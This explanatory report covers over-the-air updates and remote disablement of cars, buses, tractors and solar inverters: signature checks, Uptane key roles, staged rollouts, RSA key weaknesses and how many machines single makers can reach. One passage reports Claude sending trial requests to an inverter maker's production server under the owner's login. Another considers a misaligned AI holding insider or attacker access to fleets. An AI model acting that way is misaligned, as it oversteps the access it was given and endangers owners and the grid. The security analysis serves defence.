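# Remote disablement and over-the-air updates in vehicles, solar inverters and farm machinery

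## What are remote disablement and over-the-air updates?

An over-the-air update is new software sent to a machine over a wireless or internet link, without a workshop visit. Remote disablement means stopping or locking a machine with a command, setting or update sent from elsewhere. Both usually use the same link, so a maker that can update a tractor's engine software can generally also send software that keeps the engine from starting. Many new cars, buses, tractors and solar installations have such a link, and it stays open for years after the sale.

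Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its hardware. A telematics unit is the modem and computer that connect a vehicle or tractor to its maker's servers. A channel operator is any organisation that can send commands or updates to many machines, such as the maker, a dealer, an installer or a cloud platform. Its fleet is all the machines it can reach.

### What software controls in each machine

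In an electric car or bus, software sets how much power the battery delivers to the motor, and when and how fast the battery charges. Ruter, a Norwegian public transport company, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong in 2025. It concluded that Yutong could disable the bus through remote access to the battery and power supply, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Yutong called that technically impossible and said its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. This only partly answers Ruter's conclusion, because a bus cannot drive if its battery stops delivering power, even if nobody has touched the steering or the brakes.

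A large modern tractor uses electronic control units, small computers that each run or monitor some function of the machine. Many of those functions were mechanical on older models, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) that the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, filed against Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere machines. After an emissions fault, software may put a machine into "limp mode", which limits the engine until someone with the right tool restarts the machine. Guidance also depends on software, which uses the tractor's position from a satellite receiver to steer it along its rows.

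An inverter turns direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as the "control point" of a solar or battery installation. None of the world's almost 3 terawatts of solar capacity could work without one. *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (McCarthy, Marron and colleagues, 2024) explains that the inverter directs power from the panels to the house, the battery or the grid. It also disconnects when the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far from normal.

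For a long time, most inverters had no communication link, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Cybersecurity Basics*. A current "smart" inverter has a communication module and a control unit, and a firmware upgrade can change the control unit's logic. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) lists the parties that may communicate with the inverter through this module as users, grid operators, manufacturers, and aggregators, which are firms that manage many small systems as one.

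### The path of a message

To update a John Deere tractor remotely, a dealership technician opens a diagnostic program called Service ADVISOR Remote and chooses new software for that machine. JDLink, Deere's data service, sends the software over the mobile network to the tractor's modem. A message then appears on the cab display. If the driver accepts, the software downloads while the tractor keeps working. The driver must approve the installation in a second message and turn off the engine before it begins. The display updates and restarts, and then the controllers receive their new software. *Remote Software Updates*, the John Deere help page that describes these steps, warns against starting an update near a public road because lights and other functions may fail during the process.

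The modem also streams machine and field data to the farmer's account on Deere's servers, according to John Deere's *JDLink Connectivity*. Connected cars and buses have much the same layout, with a telematics unit between the mobile network and the controllers.

Inverters more often use the household's internet connection. Messages travel from the maker's cloud through the home router to a data logger or gateway, a small box that collects readings and forwards instructions to the inverter. Some inverters have their own cellular connection, and some older ones take updates from a USB stick. The American company Enphase makes microinverters, which sit behind each panel instead of in one large box by the meter. Messages reach them over the building's power wiring for the last few metres. Enphase's cloud contacted each device every five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000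 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*.

Even an owner standing next to an inverter may have to control it through the maker's server. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) describes the owner of a Sunshare solar inverter who had the AI model Claude work out how the maker's app communicates with its server. The resulting tool can change the inverter's real output, but while building it, Claude sent trial requests to the maker's production server, logged in as the owner.

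None of these machines strictly needs a remote connection. RSIS reports that Singapore's transport authority said in November 2025 that the country's twenty Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability. In January 2026, the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament that authorised staff have to update the software of Singapore's public buses on site, through a wired connection.

### Four powers over a machine

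People often say "remote access" as if it were one thing. It covers four powers, and an owner's position differs under each.

Reading data is the mildest use of a remote connection. An owner can often refuse it by declining the subscription or disconnecting the modem, but then loses the services that depend on it. Deere's technicians can view the cab display only with the owner's consent, according to John Deere's *Remote Display Access*. Nothing done on site can retrieve data that has already been sent. Reading data does not stop a machine, but the channel operator learns where its fleet is and what it is doing, sometimes in great detail. Enphase's chief executive said in Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii's Shaky Grid?* that his company often had more insight into the grid's performance than the utility did.

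A command makes the machine immediately do something its software already allows, such as stopping, restarting, locking, or cutting its output to a given level. Commands generally run without the owner's approval, so an owner who wants to refuse one mostly has to cut the link beforehand. Someone on site can usually reverse the effect easily by switching the machine back on, as long as the local controls still work and the sender does not repeat the command. This does not work for a lock that only the maker's server can release.

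Changing a setting alters how the machine will behave later, for instance the voltage at which an inverter disconnects. A licence is a setting that turns a function on or off according to what the owner has paid for. The owner may notice nothing on the day a setting is changed, and would find the change hard to refuse even on a well-secured device. McCarthy and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, advise that a homeowner's account should be able to monitor the inverter and respond to alerts but not to reconfigure it. To correct wrong settings, they recommend restoring a saved configuration or resetting the device to its factory state. Restoring can work on site if somebody saved the configuration after installation, but a factory reset brings back the factory's values, which may not be the ones that the local grid requires. Neither method will reinstate a licence that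 the maker's server has withdrawn.

Replacing firmware is the most far-reaching method, because new firmware can change what every command and setting does. It can also brick a device, which means damaging its software so that it no longer starts and needs repair or replacement. Owners' rights to refuse updates vary widely. A Deere operator can reject an update sent by the dealer, and cancelling the alert three times counts as a rejection. Yutong says that bus operators explicitly approve every update. Owners of rooftop solar may not be asked to approve updates.

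Undoing a firmware change is harder than refusing one. If an installation fails, Deere's display returns to its previous version and the farmer is told to call the dealer, but this doesn't help a farmer who wants to reverse an update that installed successfully. When the FTC sued, only dealers had the tool to reinstall a control unit's software. A July 2026 settlement would change this for ten years. According to the FTC, it requires Deere to offer farmers and independent repairers the means to reprogram electronic parts and to restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reported that the order still needed a judge's approval when it was filed. In Taylor Messick's *PRO Service*, one dealer already advertises a one-year licence that lets customers reprogram controllers by cable or, on some machines, wirelessly.

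Even the dealers' tool only installs files that Deere supplies, and it does not let a technician alter them. A farmer with the same tool could repair a tractor that a bad update had damaged, as long as Deere's server still provided good files.

In practice, one login may give someone all four powers. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the European solar industry association SolarPower Europe, assumes that anyone with any remote access to an installation can start and stop the inverter, change its output, load new settings and replace its software. DNV based this assumption on the weak passwords and missing access controls it had found when assessing solar sites. The assumption will be too harsh for some installations, but it is sensible for judging the worst case.

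### Why the links exist

Remote connections mostly save trips. A Deere dealer charged roughly $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, often with travel on top, and a breakdown during harvest costs the farmer far more than the repair. A technician who can read the fault codes from the office may not need to drive out. Car makers use the connection to carry out recalls that new software can fix, so the owner doesn't have to visit a workshop.

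Security is another reason to keep the link. McCarthy and colleagues advise owners to keep inverter software up to date and manufacturers to provide a secure way to update it, because people keep discovering flaws long after installation. Disconnecting an inverter makes it harder to attack remotely but also slower to repair.

Remote access is also used to disable machines on purpose. Some car makers offer to slow or immobilise a stolen vehicle, and some lenders fit devices that keep a car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. In the best-known farm case, tractors taken from a dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, in 2022 reportedly would not run after being locked remotely.

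The last reason is grid rules. *Smart Inverter Utility Experience in Hawaii* (Hoke, 2019) reports that by 2019 Hawaii required inverters to support remote upgrades, among other functions. The state had learned a few years earlier how useful remote upgrades could be.

### Hawaii, 2015

By 2015, about 51,000 customers in Hawaii, 12 percent of all households served, had rooftop solar. The standards of the time required their inverters to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This is harmless when solar is rare, but where it is widespread, a fallen tree or a lightning strike can disconnect thousands of systems at once, and the loss of their power makes the original disturbance worse. The solution was to widen the voltage and frequency limits and lengthen the wait before shutdown, so that inverters would "ride through" a short disturbance and keep supplying power.

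Enphase had made the equipment in more than 60 percent of those systems. Together with the utility, Hawaiian Electric, it worked out new limits and sent them to about 800,000 microinverters. IEEE Spectrum reported that this took a single day. Enphase put the saving at tens of millions of dollars, because nobody had to visit the houses, and in a later announcement Enphase gave the number of systems changed as about 25,000. (The magazine placed all of them on the island of Oahu; the company, which did the work, speaks of Hawaii as a whole.)

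Together, these 800,000 microinverters could deliver up to 140 megawatts, in a state whose largest fossil-fuel plant produced 180. Each could supply about 175 watts, roughly what a large television uses, which is too little to matter to the grid. The update was worth making only because it applied to so many devices. The same scale makes an aggregate command possible, which is a command that is harmless to one device but dangerous to the grid when many devices carry it out at once.

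Of the four powers, this was a change of settings, because the devices received new parameters but kept their firmware. The companies' announcement doesn't mention householders approving the change, though few would have had reason to object. Hoke, an engineer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, judged that the work would have been impossible without Enphase's communication system and harder in a market that one manufacturer did not dominate. Security analysts worry about such concentration, but in this case it helped the repair. Older inverters from other makers, which nobody could easily reach, remained a problem for the grid's stability.

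### Who might misuse a link

Five parties could use such a link to harm the owners or the public, and they differ mainly in how much security they would have to break.

The maker can send a hostile update without breaking any security measures, because it runs the servers and usually holds the signing key, the secret number that marks an update as genuine. Its machines will treat a hostile update like any other. The maker has strong commercial reasons not to send one, though a dispute over payment or repairs might tempt it to lock particular machines.

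An insider is an employee or contractor of a channel operator who uses legitimate access against the operator's wishes. One insider can do more damage if nobody else has to approve the updates or commands they send.

A government may compel the maker. SolarPower Europe treats this as a separate category, in which a state misuses installed solar capacity with the vendor's cooperation. The maker's commercial caution then offers little protection, and the technical checks on the machine do not stop the order because it arrives with the maker's own credentials. RSIS adds that a state with this ability might not need to use it, because threatening to stop another country's transport could be enough.

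The outside attacker starts with no access. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study of exposed solar equipment, assumes an attacker who works only over the public internet and never comes near the device. Where login checks are weak or absent, this attacker may be able to read or change settings, disconnect or restart an inverter, or upload firmware. An attacker who gets into the maker's systems can do more, because they can then send malicious software inside an official update.

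An AI system could occupy any of these positions. The worry is about a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the Sunshare case, Claude did what the owner wanted using the owner's login, so the maker's server had no obvious way to tell Claude from the owner. An AI agent that a maker used to write or release updates would have an insider's access, and one that broke in from outside would be in the same position as any other outside attacker.

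## How does a machine decide which updates and commands to obey?

A machine with a remote link needs some way to tell its maker's messages from a stranger's. The machine itself usually checks a digital signature on firmware, but everyday commands are often protected only by a login on the maker's server.

### From the build to the restart

To fix a fault in an inverter, the manufacturer's engineers change the source code, and a build server turns the code into an image, the file that the inverter will store and run. The image includes a version number and the name of the hardware model it fits.

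The build server then computes the image's hash, a short number that identifies the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the image, and changing a single character produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Next, the maker signs the hash with its signing key. A careful maker keeps this key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that produces signatures without revealing the key. Every inverter leaves the factory with the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them. The public key is not secret, and someone who takes an inverter apart may be able to read it.

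After that, it matters little whether the file travels through a commercial download network or on a USB stick, because any change on the way would give it a different hash from the one the maker signed. Someone who controls the network can still block the update.

The inverter computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check the maker's signature on it. It also checks the model and version number, and a car may check that it is parked and has enough battery charge. If a check fails, the machine discards the file and keeps running its old software.

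A well-designed device has two partitions, or separate areas of storage. It runs from one while it writes the new software to the other, so a power cut partway through leaves the working copy intact. It then restarts from the updated partition. If the new software doesn't start, or doesn't confirm within a set time that it is working, a timer restarts the device from the old partition. Small controllers often have no room for two copies, but a larger computer in the same vehicle can keep a backup for them.

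This fallback catches only the faults that the device's self-test checks for. An inverter that starts normally and contacts the maker's cloud would pass, even if it now disconnects at the wrong voltage.

### Secure boot and old versions

Secure boot repeats the installation signature check every time the device starts, because someone could later change the device's storage by another route, such as a cable or a flaw in the running software. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It checks the bootloader's signature before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the main firmware.

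If a check fails, the device refuses to start that software. This is sensible for a brake controller, but it means that a device whose software has been tampered with won't start unless it has an intact copy. Disabling the device may be all an attacker wants, and attackers in Poland did this to controllers at energy sites by loading corrupted firmware. Secure boot also keeps owners from running their own software, since they don't have the maker's key either.

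A signature on firmware from 2021 remains valid in 2026, even if the firmware has a publicly known flaw. The device therefore stores the lowest version number it will accept, in memory where the number can only go up, and rejects anything older. It should raise the number only after the new version has passed its trial, because otherwise it couldn't fall back to the previous version. Once the number has gone up, the maker can return to the old code only by signing it again under a new version number.

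### Uptane

A maker that signs everything with one key loses control of the whole fleet if someone steals that key. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, is designed to limit the damage if attackers steal some of the keys. A working group began writing it in 2018, published the first version in July 2019 and released version 2.1.0 in June 2023. The standard describes attacks ranging from reading updates and blocking their installation to taking control of a vehicle.

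The standard divides the maker's update servers into two repositories. The image repository holds the released images and signed metadata files listing each image's hash and size. New releases are infrequent, so staff can sign them with keys kept offline. The director repository tells each vehicle which images to install. It has to answer vehicles at any hour, so its keys are on a networked server, where they are easier to steal.

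When a car requests updates, its main update computer reports each controller's software version. The director looks the car up in an inventory database and signs a list of images for it. The car then compares this list with the image repository's metadata and installs an image only if both give the same hash and size. Controllers with enough computing power repeat the whole comparison. Weaker ones may check only the director's signature, which leaves them more vulnerable to attack.

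An earlier version of Uptane gives the example of new software for an electronic brake controller. The supplier signs the image and sends it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds the image to the image repository, notes any software on other controllers that it depends on or conflicts with, and updates the inventory database.

Each repository has four signing roles, which Uptane defines by what they sign:

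- Root signs the list of public keys that are valid for all the roles, and can revoke a stolen key.
- Targets signs the hashes and sizes of the images.
- Snapshot signs a record of which images the repository released at the same time, so that nobody can combine files from different releases.
- Timestamp signs a frequent notice of whether there is anything new, so that a vehicle can notice when someone is holding updates back.

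A role can also have a threshold, which is the minimum number of keys that must sign. Suppose each of three keys has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the threshold is two. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two keys are stolen is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. That is less than a thirtieth of the risk with one key. But thefts are often not independent. The threshold adds much less protection if all three keys are in the same building or one administrator can use them all.

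The table shows what a thief could do with different keys, assuming that the thief can also get messages to the machines.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What still stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The only signing key, in a system without Uptane | Install any firmware on every machine that accepts the key | Nothing in the signature check |
| Timestamp key of one repository | Hide new updates for a while | Cannot get an altered image accepted |
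| All the director's keys | Withhold updates or choose unsuitable combinations of genuine images; install any software on controllers that check only the director | Controllers that check both repositories reject altered images |
| All the image repository's keys | Sign altered images | Vehicles reject them as long as the director lists only genuine ones |
| Enough Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp keys from both repositories | Install any software on any vehicle within reach | Nothing, until the maker replaces the keys |
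| Enough Root keys from one repository | Replace all of that repository's other keys | The other repository's keys |
| One controller's own key | Send false reports about that controller's software | Cannot affect other controllers, if each has its own key |
| The key that identifies the maker's command server | Send commands in the maker's name | Firmware still needs its own signature |

The Uptane project's demonstration code includes attacks with no stolen keys, with a stolen director key and with both repositories compromised.

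Some controllers are too simple for public-key signatures, so the maker shares a secret key with each one and has to store all of these keys. Uptane's deployment advice recommends keeping them on an isolated server that the director can use only to check a controller's version report or encrypt an image for a controller. Staff would bring the unencrypted images to that server by hand, for example on a USB stick. Someone who broke into the director could then misuse those two functions but could not copy the keys.

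### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone signed exactly this file with the right key, but the file may still be unsafe. If an engineer introduces a fault by accident, or an intruder changes the source code before the build, the maker's system will sign the result and every machine will accept it.

Signatures therefore give no protection against an authorised signer, such as a maker acting on a government's orders. Uptane's two repositories don't change this when the same company runs both. A threshold helps against a single dishonest employee, because a second person has to sign. But the second person usually sees only a hash and a release note, and may approve an update without knowing what the code does. Carmakers may also approve the brake supplier's image without knowing what it does, if they receive finished software without its source code. Only a check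 on the software itself, ideally by someone independent of the maker, could catch a harmful update from an authorised signer.

### Why commands often have weaker checks

Firmware releases are rare, and a day's delay for offline signing does little harm, but commands can be urgent. A grid operator may need solar output cut within minutes on a sunny afternoon, and the owner of a stolen car cannot wait for two employees to fetch their signing keys. A server has to compose and send such commands automatically, so any key it uses must be online.

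Many systems don't sign individual commands. The machine checks that it has an encrypted connection to the right server and then carries out the commands it receives. The server decides whether the sender may give a command, usually by checking their login. The owner's login was enough for Claude to control the Sunshare inverter, and an installer's login may give access to thousands of devices. Some local connections have even weaker checks. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many inverters still support, has neither a login nor signatures in its basic form.

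A better design includes the device's identity, a sequence number and an expiry time in each command and signs the whole message. Someone who records a stop command from the network then can't use it again on the same machine or on another one, but an intruder on the command server can still have new commands signed.

Settings often travel the same way as commands, although their effects can last as long as those of new firmware. Even if a maker protects its firmware very well, anyone with a stolen password may therefore be able to switch off machines across its fleet or change their limits.

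### Sending an update in stages

A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad update that has passed every check. Suppose a maker has 1,000,000 machines and updates 1 percent of them, or 10,000, each hour. The update stops the machines from working, and the maker notices and halts the rollout after three hours, when 30,000 machines have the update. If the maker had sent it to every machine at once, all 1,000,000 would have failed.

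The number of machines affected is the fleet size times the share updated each hour times the hours before the maker halts the update. If the maker took a day to notice the fault instead of three hours, 240,000 machines would fail. Rare faults are harder to notice. If a fault stops one machine in 10,000, there is about a 37 percent chance that no machine in the first hour's group will fail. After three hours, the chance of having seen no failures is about 5 percent. The early group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet, and a test on combine harvesters in January is a poor guide to how they will run in August.

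A slow rollout is also risky if the update repairs a security flaw. At 1 percent an hour, the rollout takes 100 hours, just over four days. The last machines stay exposed for that long, and attackers can learn about the flaw by comparing the new firmware with the old.

A staged rollout does not catch harmful code that stays dormant until after the rollout ends. If a rollout begins on 1 March and the code activates on 1 July, the first 10,000 machines work normally, as do the rest, and the rollout ends on 5 March without a failure. On 1 July, all 1,000,000 machines stop, except any that are switched off or have the wrong date. It is then too late to halt the rollout. The automatic fallback may not help because the trial period ended months earlier, and a later update may have overwritten the old copy. A slower rollout would not help either, because whoever wrote the code could have picked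 a later date. Setting the clock forward in tests would expose a simple version of this code but might miss one that detects test conditions.

A maker can also disable its machines by accident. If it forgets to renew a digital certificate they need, they may all fail on the day the certificate expires, even if the maker installed it through a carefully staged update.

Staging is also normally a rule on the maker's server. The machines have no record of how many others have received the update, so someone who controls the server can skip the stages.

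### Equipment that outlasts its cryptography

An inverter or tractor may work for 10 to 20 years, so a machine sold in 2026 could still be checking signatures in 2046. The maker must choose a signature method that will resist attacks for that long or be able to replace it later. The method is difficult to replace if it is part of the unchangeable code that starts secure boot.

RSA is a widely used signature method whose public key contains two numbers, N and e, where N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains, anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute (p − 1)(q − 1) and from it the private number d, which is used to make signatures, and so can forge them. For example, if N = 55 and e = 3, the factors are 5 and 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40, and d is 27 because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. To sign the number 2, the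 maker computes 2²⁷ and takes the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 18. A machine checks the signature by computing 18³ = 5,832 and confirming that the remainder after dividing by 55 is 2, the number that was signed. Real keys use an N with hundreds of digits, which is far harder to factor than 55.

Since every machine contains the public key, an attacker who can factor N would be able to forge updates that pass the signature check and secure boot, without breaking into the maker's systems. Machines that were properly updated years earlier would also be at risk for as long as they accept the old key.

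The maker can fix this by sending an update, signed with the old key, that installs a new key and a new method. This has to happen while the old key is still safe, because after that a forger could send the same kind of update. A tractor that is offline for those years would miss the change. Some old controllers may also lack the memory for the new method. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a new US standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA with a 2048-bit key.

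### The findings of 2026

In 2026, AI systems made attacks on old RSA keys cheaper. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes two factoring records from September. A team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit test number, using software that its coding agent Devin helped build and run. The work took about three weeks and roughly $400,000 of computing. RSA-896, an 896-bit number, was factored sixteen days later. Both efforts used a known factoring method, and the AI systems contributed engineering. The paper puts the cost of factoring a 1024-bit key at $30 million. That is $30 a machine for a key that controls a million machines. The paper places 2048-bit keys about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

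TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that, also in September, researchers forged signatures for a 1024-bit key without factoring it. In November, two Google DeepMind AI agents working with cryptographers repeated the attack in less than four days, compared with five months for the first team. The computing needed for one forged signature fell from 1,380 core-years to 391, according to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). A core-year is one processor core running for a year. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation.

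This method is poorly suited to forging firmware because it needs about four billion signatures on data the attacker chooses, and a maker's offline key may sign only a few hundred images a year. Even a service making a hundred signatures a second would need about fifteen months. Antipov adds that the attack doesn't apply if the signing device computes the hash itself, and that DeepMind tested it on a software simulation of such a device.

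A second DeepMind result concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. After shared preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key, each further key would be about 30 times cheaper to break. This figure is calculated, and nobody has yet built the program. Neither result breaks 2048-bit keys, which remain secure according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows systems to check old ones. A machine that still accepts firmware signed with a 1024-bit key would also accept firmware forged by someone who had broken that key.

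On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

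Makers of vehicles and inverters therefore can't tell from the statement whether their signatures are affected. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most firmware signatures in use rely on one of those two methods. It seems wise for a maker designing a machine to last until 2046 to follow his advice, since "no immediate threat" offers little assurance over twenty years.

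Switching to a new signature method once may not be enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though no working system was affected. On 30 November, the company published four papers on the mathematics behind the new standards. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack these standards, including ML-DSA, and the other three support their security. The attack is far from practical, and the December statement says the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

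*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to be able to replace the algorithms in their systems. The maker of a tractor or inverter has to provide for this before the sale, by including spare memory and a first-stage program that can accept more than one signature method.

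## How many organisations can reach large fleets?

The harm a stolen key or a hostile order can do depends on how many machines will accept it. Inverter makers rarely publish that number, so most estimates start from shipments, the total capacity of the inverters a maker has delivered. Shipments are usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

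### Inverters

Makers shipped 589 GW of solar inverters worldwide in 2024. Two Chinese companies shipped 55 percent of that, Huawei with 176 GW and Sungrow with 148 GW. PV Tech's *APAC led 589GW global PV inverters shipments in 2024* reports these figures from the market analyst Wood Mackenzie. For the first time in ten years, no other maker had more than 5 percent. Huawei outsold Sungrow in China and Europe, while Sungrow led in the United States, India and the Middle East.

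Public figures for 2025 give less detail about individual makers. Wood Mackenzie's *Sungrow and Huawei retain top positions* (2026) covers 23 makers, 16 of them Chinese, that together accounted for about 90 percent of that year's shipments. Analysts disagree about which company is the largest. Sungrow (2026) announced in August that S&P Global had again ranked it first.

For Europe, DNV's study for SolarPower Europe gives each maker's shipments from 2015 to 2023, about 350 GW in all. DNV assumed a maker can reach 70 percent of its inverters. It called this conservative and thought more than 90 percent of small systems were online, partly because some makers limit the warranty on inverters that are offline. The table shows the seven largest makers under both assumptions.

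| Maker | Home country | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | Within reach at 70 percent (GW) | Within reach at 90 percent (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 | 103 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 | 49 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 | 23 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| Growatt | China | 13 | 9 | 12 |

DNV wrote that seven inverter makers could each remotely reach more than 10 GW of capacity. If 70 percent of shipped capacity is reachable, DNV's own shipment figures put six makers above 10 GW, with Growatt just below. Six smaller makers, including Italy's Fimer and Spain's Ingeteam, could each reach between 4 and 8 GW.

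These totals are already out of date. PV Tech's *Solar inverter market to shrink in 2025-26* (2025) reports that Europe received another 88 GW in 2024 and that Wood Mackenzie expected 83 GW for 2025. If Huawei kept its share of about a third, it delivered roughly 55 GW more in those two years.

Many of the numbers in the public debate come from trade bodies. DNV's study for SolarPower Europe had technical input from the European Inverter Forum. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) has a more direct interest because it wants the EU to favour European inverters, and the founders of its own inverter forum include SMA, Fronius and SolarEdge, which compete with Huawei and Sungrow.

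ESMC's *Proposed amendments to the CSA2* tells EU lawmakers that two Chinese companies "control remote access" to 168 GW. Huawei and Sungrow shipped exactly that amount according to DNV's data, so the claim assumes that every inverter they shipped is installed and online. Using DNV's figure of 70 percent instead would give 118 GW.

ESMC is also the source of the common claim that around 80 percent of Europe's new solar systems use Chinese inverters. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) repeats it, but also gives a lower figure from the research group Loom: 61 percent of Europe's inverter imports in 2024 came from China. Both could be right, for example if Loom measured value, since cheap Chinese inverters would make up a larger share of capacity than of spending. In DNV's data, the Chinese makers listed by name account for 226 GW, or 64 percent of everything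 shipped to Europe over the nine years.

### Cars, buses and tractors

Vehicle makers publish their sales more often than the number of vehicles they can still reach. Tesla had delivered nearly nine million cars by the end of 2025, almost all with a data link, though some have since been scrapped. A recall in December 2023 is better evidence of its reach, because Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to about two million cars in the United States, nearly all the cars it had sold there. General Motors has more than ten million subscribers to OnStar, its connected-car service. Deere set a target of 1.5 million connected machines by 2026.

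Yutong sold 17,149 buses outside China in 2025, about 22 percent more than the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). Some of its buses abroad, such as the twenty in Singapore, have no remote update link. Yutong's fleet is much smaller than Tesla's, but a bus carries far more people than a car, and a city may buy much of its electric fleet from one maker.

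Control of vehicles is more concentrated than the number of brands suggests. Volkswagen, Audi, Skoda and Porsche belong to one group, and the tractor brands Case IH and New Holland belong to another. Whether one server can reach every brand in a group depends on how far the group has merged its software, which a buyer can't easily find out.

### Why shipments can overstate control

DNV's data show about 350 GW of inverters delivered to Europe by the end of 2023. But Europe had only about 337 GW of solar installed in 2024, including systems built before 2015. Although the two figures may cover slightly different countries, some of the inverters were probably still in warehouses or had replaced broken ones.

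Large solar plants, which make up about 35 percent of Europe's capacity, are a bigger exception. Their operators normally send commands through their own control systems, and DNV reports that the inverter maker usually has no direct access once the plant is running. If DNV is right, ESMC's head, Christoph Podewils, was too broad in saying that every maker has internet access to its inverters (quoted in Euronext's *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*).

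The maker still supplies the firmware for those plants. A firewall can block the maker's commands, but it won't stop dormant code in an update the operator installs. DNV also found that many large plants lack basic barriers between parts of their networks.

A maker's share of a continent's market is also a poor guide to its share in one island or country. Enphase is too small to appear by name in DNV's European data, yet it had equipped more than 60 percent of Hawaii's solar systems when it changed their settings in 2015. The IEA reports that South Korean inverter makers, who have a commercial interest in the issue, have complained that their country relies on Chinese suppliers for more than 90 percent of its inverters.

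### Platforms shared by separate brands

Shipment figures can also understate a company's control, because some companies can reach inverters they did not make. Solarman, which would not appear in a ranking of inverter makers, runs a cloud service for managing solar systems remotely. According to SolarPower Europe, it has access to roughly 200 GW, about 7 percent of the world's solar capacity and more than Huawei shipped in 2024. Security researchers have found serious flaws in Solarman's platform and in that of Deye, a Chinese inverter maker.

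Data loggers are often the source of this kind of concentration. A small inverter maker that doesn't want to build and run its own cloud may buy loggers from a specialist, and these connect to the specialist's server. If ten brands use the same logger, someone who controls that server may be able to send commands to all ten brands' inverters.

White-label makers build products that other companies sell under their own names. Deye, for example, has built inverters for the American company Sol-Ark. A market survey may count the maker's brand and the seller's brand separately, even though the maker writes the firmware for both and may hold the signing key. Takeovers have a similar effect. DNV lists 10 GW for Fimer and 4 GW for ABB, but Fimer bought ABB's solar inverter business in 2020 and may be able to reach both sets of inverters.

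Modem suppliers' control is harder to assess. A cellular modem has its own processor and firmware, and a few companies, the largest of which is China's Quectel, supply modems for many kinds of machines. A supplier that can update the modem remotely could at least cut the machine's connection. To stop the machine itself, the supplier would also need to reach the controllers through the modem, and a well-designed machine would reject commands without a valid signature.

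Several channel operators can often reach the same inverter, so cutting off one may leave others in control of it. Adding up the capacity each operator can reach would also overstate the total, because some inverters would be counted more than once. DNV notes that installers, aggregators and home-energy app companies generally connect through an interface built by the maker, so the maker decides what each of them can do. Installers usually reach only the systems they installed, but DNV warns that a large installer could control enough capacity to endanger the grid.

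### What one maker could switch off at noon

Three numbers give a rough estimate of the power that one operator could remove:

power lost = capacity shipped × share within reach × share of full output at that moment

Huawei had shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe by the end of 2023. With remote access to 70 percent of that capacity, it could control about 80 GW. The solar panels connected to these inverters never all produce full power at once, because clouds always cover some of the continent and many roofs face east or west. If we assume that they produce half their full output at noon on a clear day in early summer, Huawei could switch off about 40 GW.

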